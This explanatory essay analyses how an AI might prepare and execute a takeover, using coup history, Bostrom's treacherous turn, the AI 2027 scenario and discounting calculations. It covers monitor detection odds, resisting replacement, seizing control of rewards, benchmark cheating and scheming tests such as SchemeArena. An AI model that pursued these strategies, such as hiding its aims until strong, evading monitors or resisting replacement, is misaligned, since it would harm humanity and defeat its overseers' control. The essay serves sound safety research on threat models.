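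### The case for preparation

An AI that starts with no allies, money or access has to get them before it can seize power. If nobody else wants the takeover, nobody else will carry the plan from one stage to the next, so the AI must care about the result from the first step. Its goal horizon has to cover the preparation, the execution and the time it needs to use that power.

The early steps may also require an AI to behave well for a long time, and pass up other things it wants, so that people will deploy it. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that long-term goals justify such sacrifices more easily. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, with closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. An AI that only wanted to have fun tonight would gain nothing from behaving well for a year.

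Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known account of an AI takeover in stages. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, the takeover has four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. In the second, the AI becomes the main contributor to its own improvement and quickly grows far more capable. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes from human control if it needs to. In the fourth, overt implementation, it carries out the plan, perhaps killing people at the start so they can't oppose it.

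The third and fourth phases roughly match the preparation and execution of a coup, but coup plotters usually act while they are still the weaker side. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a book extract, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes only when it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Such an AI has to achieve more during its preparation than coup plotters do, and its execution depends less on chance.

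The covert phase could be long. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group guide, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent machine's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse. Davis asks whether the relation might be more like an elephant's to a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice. If he is right, even a very intelligent AI might have to gain power slowly.

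Bostrom's phases have no dates. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, does give dates. It follows an invented American company through a series of AI systems called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and it has two endings. These are the main events in the ending where the company doesn't slow down:

| Date | Event | Months since the scheming began |
|---|---|---|
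| September 2027 | Agent-4 understands that its aims differ from the company's and is willing to scheme | 0 |
| November 2027 | The company starts using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has secretly designed to serve Agent-4 | 2 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 could attempt an open coup but considers it too risky | 3 |
| 2028 | Agent-5 gains almost complete autonomy and directs a fast build-up of robots | 4–15 |
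| 2029 | Agent-5 and its Chinese rival agree on a joint successor that serves them both | 16–27 |
| Mid-2030 | The successor attacks, and most people die within hours | About 33 |

In the scenario, preparation takes about 33 months and execution takes hours, much as in the slower coups. This is weak evidence, because its writers made up both figures. They thought that AI progress in 2027 could be up to about five times faster or slower than they showed. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

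The scenario also doesn't imply that an AI must care about outcomes 33 months away before it will attempt a coup. In December 2027 people could probably still have switched Agent-5 off, and it waited because it wanted to be almost certain of winning. If an open coup had an even chance of success then and was certain to succeed in mid-2030, only an AI that discounted the future by less than about 2.3 per cent a month would wait the extra 30 months. A less patient one would try in December 2027, if it thought a coup worthwhile at all. Making an AI less patient could therefore make it try sooner, though with a worse chance of success.

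### The case for execution

The same scenario gives some support to the opposite view. According to AI 2027's own summary, the AI has little trouble getting people to deploy it ever more widely, because they already wanted to. They give it access to the government and the armed forces for their own reasons, much as South Korea merged its military security organisations for reasons unrelated to the coup Chun Doo Hwan later staged. An AI that replaced Agent-5 in December 2027 and cared only about the following week would find most of the preparation done.

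That AI would have to care about the last step and about using the power, but not about the months of preparation. The coups in Egypt, Libya, Chile, Spain and Benin all took less than four days to carry out, even by the longest estimate. If an AI takeover were as quick, a goal horizon of a week could be enough.

An AI with a fairly modest goal horizon might also start preparing. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argues that an AI can have a reason to scheme if its chance of taking over comes soon enough for it to care, even if it doesn't care equally about all future times. Fast AI progress could bring that chance closer. An AI that cares only about the next year has no reason to begin a ten-year plan, but it might begin the same plan if faster research cut it to nine months.

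How long the AI needs to use its power depends on its goal. The Portuguese captains wanted to end a colonial war and change the political system, which takes months or years. An AI whose only goal is a high score on its current task could get one within seconds of taking control of the scoring.

### Four agents

Suppose that a takeover needs twelve months of preparation and two days of execution, and that the AI can use its power immediately. The horizons then differ for four kinds of agent:

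| Agent | Goal horizon | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares everything itself | Twelve months and two days | A few weeks at a time, or up to a year if it can't reverse its early choices |
| Meets a ready opportunity | Two days | Two days |
| Gathers resources for quick returns | One day | One day |
| A succession of one-hour instances with a shared aim | Twelve months and two days | An hour, plus enough foresight to leave useful notes |

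**An agent that prepares everything itself** must care about the result for the whole period, but it doesn't have to plan the whole period in advance. Nasser led the Free Officers for almost three years and made his final plan in a few days. Agent-4 in AI 2027 can't work out exactly what it wants, so it gives Agent-5 the general aim of gathering power and making the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later. This can work because money, trust and access are useful for almost any later plan. The agent needs more foresight when an early choice closes off later ones. For example, a young man who hopes to overthrow the king has to decide whether to become an officer or a doctor.

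**An agent that meets a ready opportunity** could be an AI that looks after a government's computer systems and finds that it can control all of them. Both its horizons can be two days, although it has to recognise the opportunity and plan those two days well. Developers couldn't rely on a short goal horizon to stop it. The two days might also take longer on the calendar, because, as Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an AI could find ways to stop and restart its internal clock.

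**An agent that gathers resources for quick returns** may never think about a takeover. Suppose a company rewards an AI every evening for the orders it has processed that day. The AI asks for more computing power to process more orders that day, and gets it. The next day it asks for permission to approve its own purchases, because it processes fewer orders when it has to wait for a manager. Each request increases that day's reward, and the company never takes anything back. After three years the AI practically runs the company, although it has never planned past the end of the day.

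If this happened in many companies and governments, people might lose control of them without any AI having tried to seize it. This wouldn't be a takeover as defined here, but it might leave people about as powerless. The Portuguese captains' organisation grew in a similar way, since most of them joined to petition about promotions.

This agent has weaknesses that a patient schemer lacks. It won't hide its abilities today to gain an advantage next month, or build defences against being switched off next year. Carlsmith also thinks that agents with short-term goals are more likely to give up power once they have finished using it. That helps less if the agent uses its power every day, because losing access would then set back its goals within the day and give it a reason to resist. Its goals could also change. AI 2027 describes how training might reward an AI so often for acquiring resources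 that it comes to want them for their own sake.

**A succession of short-lived instances** can have a goal horizon longer than the life of any one instance. In AI 2027, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, which happens all the time in their work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and grow. Bostrom suggests that an AI might not care about its own end if it expected its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers would trust the next system more.

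An instance that runs for an hour can therefore care about what happens in a year, just as a dying person can care about their grandchildren. Limiting each run to an hour shortens the time in which one instance can act, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the instance's goal horizon. The instances do need compatible aims. Carlsmith explains in *Scheming AIs* that later agents have to push for the same outcome, but an earlier agent doesn't have to think of them as "itself". If each instance wanted power for itself alone, it would have no reason to help the next. Carlsmith doesn't know which kind of goal to expect, but he notes that developers often copy models and run them on different machines, which may affect what an AI counts as itself.

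Short-lived agents can also complete a long project without sharing a long-term aim. Carlsmith imagines someone who asks an AI for a legal and ethical way to make a billion dollars by the end of next year. The AI cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion, so Carlsmith thinks it may be best to regard it as a succession of agents. If the person can recognise good suggestions, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to make them. Together the suggestions add up to a long-term plan, but the long goal horizon is the person's. This seems much safer than an AI with a long-term goal of its own, provided that the AI can't take control of the reward. If it can, every instance has an immediate opportunity to do so.

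### A worked example with discounting

If an AI discounts the future gradually instead of having a sharp cut-off, an attempt is worth making if

*p* × *V* × *d*<sup>*T*</sup> > *B*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of power, *d* is the monthly discount factor, *T* is the number of months until the payoff and *B* is the value of not trying. Failure is worth nothing. Solving for *T* gives the longest attempt worth making:

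*T* < ln(*pV*/*B*) / ln(1/*d*)

Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of success, values power at ten times what it gets by not trying (*V* = 10*B*), and discounts by 10 per cent a month (*d* = 0.9). It will try only if success would bring it power within about 10.4 months. A plan that would take twelve months is worth 3*B* × 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 0.85*B*, which is less than *B*, so the AI refuses it. An opportunity that would take two days is worth 2.98*B*, so the AI takes it.

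Its goals are the same in both cases. If somebody else did the first seven weeks of the twelve-month plan, the rest would fit within the limit and the AI would carry it out. So neither phase sets the horizon for every AI. An AI needs a horizon as long as the time left before the payoff, which includes the preparation only if the AI has to do it.

The table shows the limit for other chances of success and other values of power:

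| Chance of success | *V* = 3*B* | *V* = 10*B* | *V* = 100*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never worth trying | Never worth trying | 21.9 months |
| 30% | Never worth trying | 10.4 months | 32.3 months |
| 60% | 5.6 months | 17.0 months | 38.9 months |
| 90% | 9.4 months | 20.9 months | 42.7 months |

Once an attempt is worth making at all, doubling either *p* or *V* adds about 6.6 months to the limit. But *p* can't go above 1, so an AI with *V* = 10*B* would never accept a plan longer than about 22 months, even if it were certain to win. *V* has no upper limit, and it could be very large for an AI with an open-ended goal, which can always use more resources.

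*V* could also be small, or negative. As Thorstad points out, taking power here means disempowering humanity, and an AI that cared even moderately about people would subtract that harm from *V*. If this brought *V* down from 10*B* to 3*B*, the AI in the example would refuse even an immediate opportunity with a 30 per cent chance of success.

The discount factor makes a bigger difference than these other numbers. With *p* = 0.3 and *V* = 10*B*, an AI that discounts by 1 per cent a month would accept a plan lasting up to about nine years, while one that discounts by 50 per cent a month would accept a plan lasting up to about seven weeks.

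The formula assumes that the AI gives up *B* as soon as it starts to prepare, which may be wrong. A plotting officer keeps drawing his salary until the night of the coup, and Agent-4 mostly does the work that the company gives it. Suppose the AI can prepare for twelve months without losing its ordinary benefits, and that not trying is still worth *B* at the end. It can then make a two-day attempt worth 2.98*B* instead of keeping *B*, a gain of 1.98*B*. When the AI starts to prepare, that gain is worth 0.56*B*. The AI should therefore prepare if it loses less than 0.56*B* from the effort and the risk of discovery.

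This weakens the case for relying on impatience as a safeguard. An AI with a strict two-day cut-off wouldn't spend a year preparing, but an AI that merely discounts the future might, if it had to give up almost nothing to do so.

### Objections to counting only the execution

A plan that is carried out quickly can demand more skill than a slow one, because it leaves less time to correct mistakes. An AI that acted within two days might have as little time for this as Luttwak's coup plotters. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of working, and fails if any step fails. It would succeed about 36 per cent of the time, or about 95 per cent if the AI had time to retry each failed step once.

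That skill is part of the AI's task horizon, which is separate from how far ahead it cares. Otelo spent three weeks writing the plan for a 19-hour operation, so an AI might need to be able to do weeks of expert work to seize an opportunity that lasts days. If planning also took the AI three weeks, the two-day opportunity would pay off after 23 days. The discounting AI would still take it, valuing it at 2.77*B*, but an AI with a strict two-day cut-off would not.

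A second difficulty is that an agent may wait a very long time for an opportunity like Captain Sanogo's in Mali if it never prepares. If an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting such an opportunity each month, its chance over a year is about 0.1 per cent. But among a thousand such systems, the chance that at least one will meet one within the year is about 70 per cent.

That figure assumes the thousand chances are independent, which they probably wouldn't be, because many systems would work under the same safeguards. Opportunities to take over one company would also be much more common than opportunities to take decisive control of human affairs, which may not exist at present. But the chance grows if people keep giving AI systems more authority, and shrinks if they avoid giving any one system too much. The argument that execution time sets the horizon therefore assumes that somebody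 does the preparation, even if unintentionally.

The most serious objection is that a coup takes over only one country, not the world. Coup plotters can win in a day because officers and officials across the country will mostly obey whoever holds the centre of government. The world has no such centre, so an AI that seized one government would still face the others. In AI 2027, Agent-5 has the American government largely under its influence by 2028, but it still has to make a deal with the Chinese AI in 2029.

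AIs could gain a great deal of power without humanity losing its own, as the philosopher Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He distinguishes between AIs exercising illegitimate power over people, people losing the ability to build good lives for themselves, and humanity losing its influence over the course of civilisation. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AIs, and he thinks the case for expecting such AIs is speculative.

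If an AI's goal requires control of the whole world, seizing one state in two days may be only the first step. Suppose the AI then needed eleven more months to overcome the other states, and its overall chance of success was still 30 per cent. The attempt would be worth about 0.94*B*, so the AI in the example would refuse it. An AI that needed control of only one government wouldn't have to wait the extra eleven months, and losing even one government to an AI could be a disaster.

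Execution times from coups are therefore better evidence about how fast an AI could seize a state than about how fast it could take over the world. They would be more relevant to a world takeover if the AI, or copies of it that shared its aims, already worked inside most of the powerful governments and could act in all of them at once. Installing them there would take much longer than two days.

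## How would an AI's preparation differ from a human conspiracy's?

Human plotters spend much of their preparation winning the support of other people. The Soviet plotters of 1964 spent half a year canvassing the Central Committee, and the Portuguese captains built committees and contacts between army units. An AI that needed few or no human allies could skip the slowest part of this work. But it would start without a rank, a salary or a body, all of which every officer has.

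### If there is nobody to persuade

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, rather than AI systems that seize it for themselves. It argues that AI could remove a coup leader's need for human supporters. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. A ruler who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would not need to persuade anyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Autonomous weapons that obey one person would not provide this protection.

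The argument assumes AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, but not a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

This fits the palace coups fairly well. Hua Guofeng needed the agreement of about six people and was ready in 25 days at most, so a plotter who needed nobody might be faster still. But one of Forethought's own scenarios suggests that preparation could be slow even when the plotter hardly has to persuade anyone. In it, the head of a government AI project gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. On his orders, they build a secret loyalty to him into every later system. His robots surround the White House only after the armed forces have deployed drones, tanks and communication networks that run on these systems.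 He has to wait through several generations of AI and a round of military purchasing, which could easily take years.

In another scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters make it tell all of them that the army already supports the coup. The plotters would then be doing what Singh calls "making a fact", but without using a radio station. Singh doubts that private messages create common knowledge, but an officer who knows that his colleagues use the same adviser can guess that they are hearing the same message.

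### From a person's coup to an AI's

Forethought thinks such coups are possible whether or not developers manage to give AI systems the aims they intend. If the developers fail without noticing, AI systems that only pretend to be loyal might help a coup leader win and could later take power from him, in which case he would have done their preparation for them.

Without such a person, the comparison with an AI takeover is weaker. Most of the coup leaders Forethought describes already hold senior positions. A president can demand that military systems obey him, and the chief executive of an AI company can order changes to its next model. A misaligned AI would have to do these things without authority or get someone who has it to do them. Weapons that obeyed only the president would not obey the AI either, unless it had tampered with them.

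An AI might also have to win over other AIs. Copies of the same model may share its aims, but a competitor's model may not, and it could report the plot if it learned of it, as two officers reported Tejero's in 1978. Shared aims also carry a risk, because investigators who find a hidden aim in one copy have reason to suspect all of them, whereas a captured officer can betray only the plotters he knows about.

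Forethought's argument makes it plausible that an AI could take over a heavily automated state with few human allies, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could prepare a takeover quickly today, when armies still consist mostly of people.

### Tasks handed over for ordinary reasons

Companies are already giving AI systems more of their work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It has ordinary reasons for this, such as cheaper and faster research, and also hopes the system will help make AI safer. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge the results, and decide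 whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Forethought expects competition to push AI companies and armed forces to automate more, and expects governments to automate partly to improve their services. By the test used earlier for careers, this automation is not preparation for a takeover, because these institutions would do it anyway. But it can leave an AI with less to prepare, and it could happen much faster than an officer's rise through the ranks. A company can give a thousand copies of a model new permissions in an afternoon, and can withdraw them just as quickly, so an AI that waited for a better moment might lose its access.

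### No rank, no body and a written record

An AI can't hold an officer's commission, and it generally can't own property or sign a contract in its own name. It would need people or companies to do these things for it, knowingly or not, so it would still have to do some of the recruiting it was supposed to avoid. It would also need people or robots for physical work, and robots are still expensive and limited. Forethought cites an estimate of $18 an hour for running a humanoid robot, which might fall below $1 with mass production. It also accepts that building a military force today is slow and visible because it takes many people.

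Thinking faster would speed up only part of an AI's preparation. Forethought suggests that a future AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. At that rate, the three weeks that Otelo spent on his operational plan would shrink to between an hour and a half and 17 hours. But those three weeks were only about 9 per cent of the 227 days between the meeting at Alcáçovas and the coup. Most of the rest depended on other people, who would have taken just as long to change their minds.

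Developers can also watch an AI more closely than governments watch their officers. Lourenço and Otelo agreed on a coup while changing a tyre at two in the morning, and nobody else heard them. A developer can keep a record of nearly everything an AI writes and does.

Running many copies raises the risk of discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 copies of a model run around the clock and spend one hour in a thousand on a plot, and that monitors detect one in every 10,000 hours of plotting. The copies would plot for 240 hours a day, with about a 49 per cent chance of going undetected for 30 days and practically no chance of going undetected for a year. Ten human plotters with the leak rate used earlier would have a 30 per cent chance of going undetected for a year.

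However, a record is useful only if somebody notices what is in it, and monitoring can backfire. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) used *SchemeArena*, a set of tests for covert behaviour, and found that several models behaved covertly more often when monitors could see their actions but not their reasoning. They suggest that the models treated partial monitoring as something to work around.

### Why an AI might not wait

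Developers replace their models often. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A misaligned AI that expected a successor with different aims might therefore have only a few months to act. Its developers might also discover its aims and retrain it, or another AI might seize power first. The Egyptian and Turkish plotters acted early because they thought the government was about to move against them, and an AI could act early for the same reason.

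Suppose an AI has a 4 per cent chance of a successful takeover now and would have a 40 per cent chance in a year, because people would have given it more access. If it has only a 5 per cent chance of still being in use with the same aims by then, waiting gives it an overall chance of 2 per cent, so acting now is better for it. If it has a 20 per cent chance of still being in use with those aims, waiting gives it 8 per cent, so waiting is better.

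But acting now can be better than waiting and still be worse than not trying at all. In the earlier discounting example, an AI valued power at ten times what it got by not trying (10*B* against *B*). A 4 per cent chance of power is worth 0.4*B*, so this AI would rather do its job and let its developers replace it. If replacement would deprive it of most of what it wants, leaving it with only 0.3*B*, it would try for power. Its decision therefore depends as much on what it expects to happen after its replacement as on the date.

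An AI that expects its successor to share its aims, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, has less reason to hurry. Most AIs could not count on having such a successor, because their developers choose how it is trained and will try to remove any faults they have noticed. An AI that cares only about its current task has no reason to mind being replaced in ten weeks.

There is a little experimental evidence. Ruan and colleagues put pressure on some agents, for example by telling them they would be decommissioned and replaced if they failed to make progress. The pressure often led the agents to reason about scheming without acting on it.

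Pressure on an AI to act early makes a takeover attempt more likely, but the attempt would come while the AI was weaker, and a failed attempt would be a warning. People might not make good use of that warning. The Spanish authorities caught Tejero plotting a coup in 1978, but he still stormed parliament in 1981.

### How long a task can current systems do?

However much time it had, an AI would need to be good enough at long and difficult work to use it. The best-known measurements come from METR, which times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. Such a curve can take this form:

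*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50 per cent task horizon.

The figures for recent models are very uncertain. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that just five take 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length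 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

| Model | 50 per cent task horizon | Uncertainty | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Metavert |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Depends on how METR counts cheating | Metavert |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Newer and longer tasks | Faisal |

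GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many tasks that METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure counts cheating attempts as failures, the middle one excludes them, and the highest counts them as successes.

The growth rate is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

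If Otelo worked 40 hours a week, his plan took about 120 hours. With a horizon of 40 hours and an invented β of 0.7, an AI would have about a 32 per cent chance of completing a task of that length, and an 80 per cent chance only on tasks of about five and a half hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will have a horizon of 120 hours in less than six months. But these horizons were mostly measured on tasks that a computer can mark, and a plan for a coup can't be marked until it has worked or failed.

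### Work that a computer can't mark

AI systems do much worse at work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update includes some open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

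The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These would be serious faults in a plotter, who has to recognise a bad plan before trying it.

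*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark figures with data from inside AI companies. Extrapolating from METR's measurements, Naam estimates that the best models of September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Agents can also manage much longer tasks at a lower success rate. According to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of the research tasks that its staff give them and that take people two to four hours. Even so, METR's horizons are probably a poor guide to how well an AI could prepare something as messy as a coup.

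### Eleven days on Fermat

Teams of AI agents can already pursue one aim for longer than a week. In August 2026, Anthropic had agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Working largely autonomously, they finished in eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they contributed no mathematics and wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work and proved the statements.

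A platform called Prove2Me kept a plain-language description of each statement so agents could find and reuse earlier work. Anthropic reports that the project produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text a language model writes. The main steps closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, so the agents had a known route to the result.

Eleven days is close to the 15 to 25 days Hua Guofeng needed to prepare the arrest of the Gang of Four. But a team proving a theorem has advantages that a conspiracy lacks. People gave the agents their goal, their computers and a way of sharing notes, and nobody was trying to stop them. The agents also learned from Lean at once when a step was wrong, while plotters may not find out that they misjudged a colonel until the night of the coup.

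### Why ability says little about aims

METR explains that an AI agent's task horizon measures how long a person would need to do a task, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A long task horizon also doesn't show that an agent cares about the future, since an agent that does a working week's task in a day may have no interest in what happens the next day.

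METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Much of a coup's preparation can be split up in the same way. If the Soviet plotters had spoken to all 170 members of the Central Committee for an hour each, that would have been 170 short tasks, plus the harder job of coordinating the plot. An AI with a modest task horizon might therefore manage more of a long preparation than its horizon suggests.

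None of this shows that an AI wants power, because being able to complete a long project doesn't imply wanting power. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reveals a little more about aims, since it suggests a willingness to break rules for a good result. But that result was a score on the current task, and an AI could cheat for a score without caring about what happens after the task.

### Tests for hidden goals

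Researchers call an AI's covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals "scheming". Ruan and colleagues test for it with 400 scenarios, each of which gives an agent a harmless short task, some tools and a set of files. The researchers can add a long-term goal, such as self-preservation, along with pressure to pursue it and hints about how to do so. They can also vary how much the monitors see. All five AI agents they tested schemed much more often when the instructions included a long-term goal, although they sometimes schemed without one.

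The comparisons in these tests are more useful than the overall rates of scheming, because they show what changes when researchers add a goal or a hint. The rates don't estimate how often AI systems scheme in ordinary use, since the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it. They also used fairly old models, such as o4-mini, both to choose the scenarios and in the tests.

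Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute had criticised earlier tests of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has also relied too much on anecdotes and too little on control conditions. In one well-known experiment, the researchers told a model to achieve its goal in the long term and said that nothing else mattered. An experiment like this can test whether a model can scheme for a goal, but it is poor evidence that the model would have such a goal by itself.

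*SchemeArena* answers part of this criticism, because it has many scenarios and compares agents with and without a supplied goal. But a "long-term goal" in these tests is a line in the instructions for a short task, and an agent that acts on it during the task might drop it as soon as the instructions change. To estimate a goal horizon, researchers could offer an agent the same gain after an hour, a month or a year, and see how much it would give up for each. *SchemeArena* varies the goal, the pressure, the hints and the monitoring, but not the delay.
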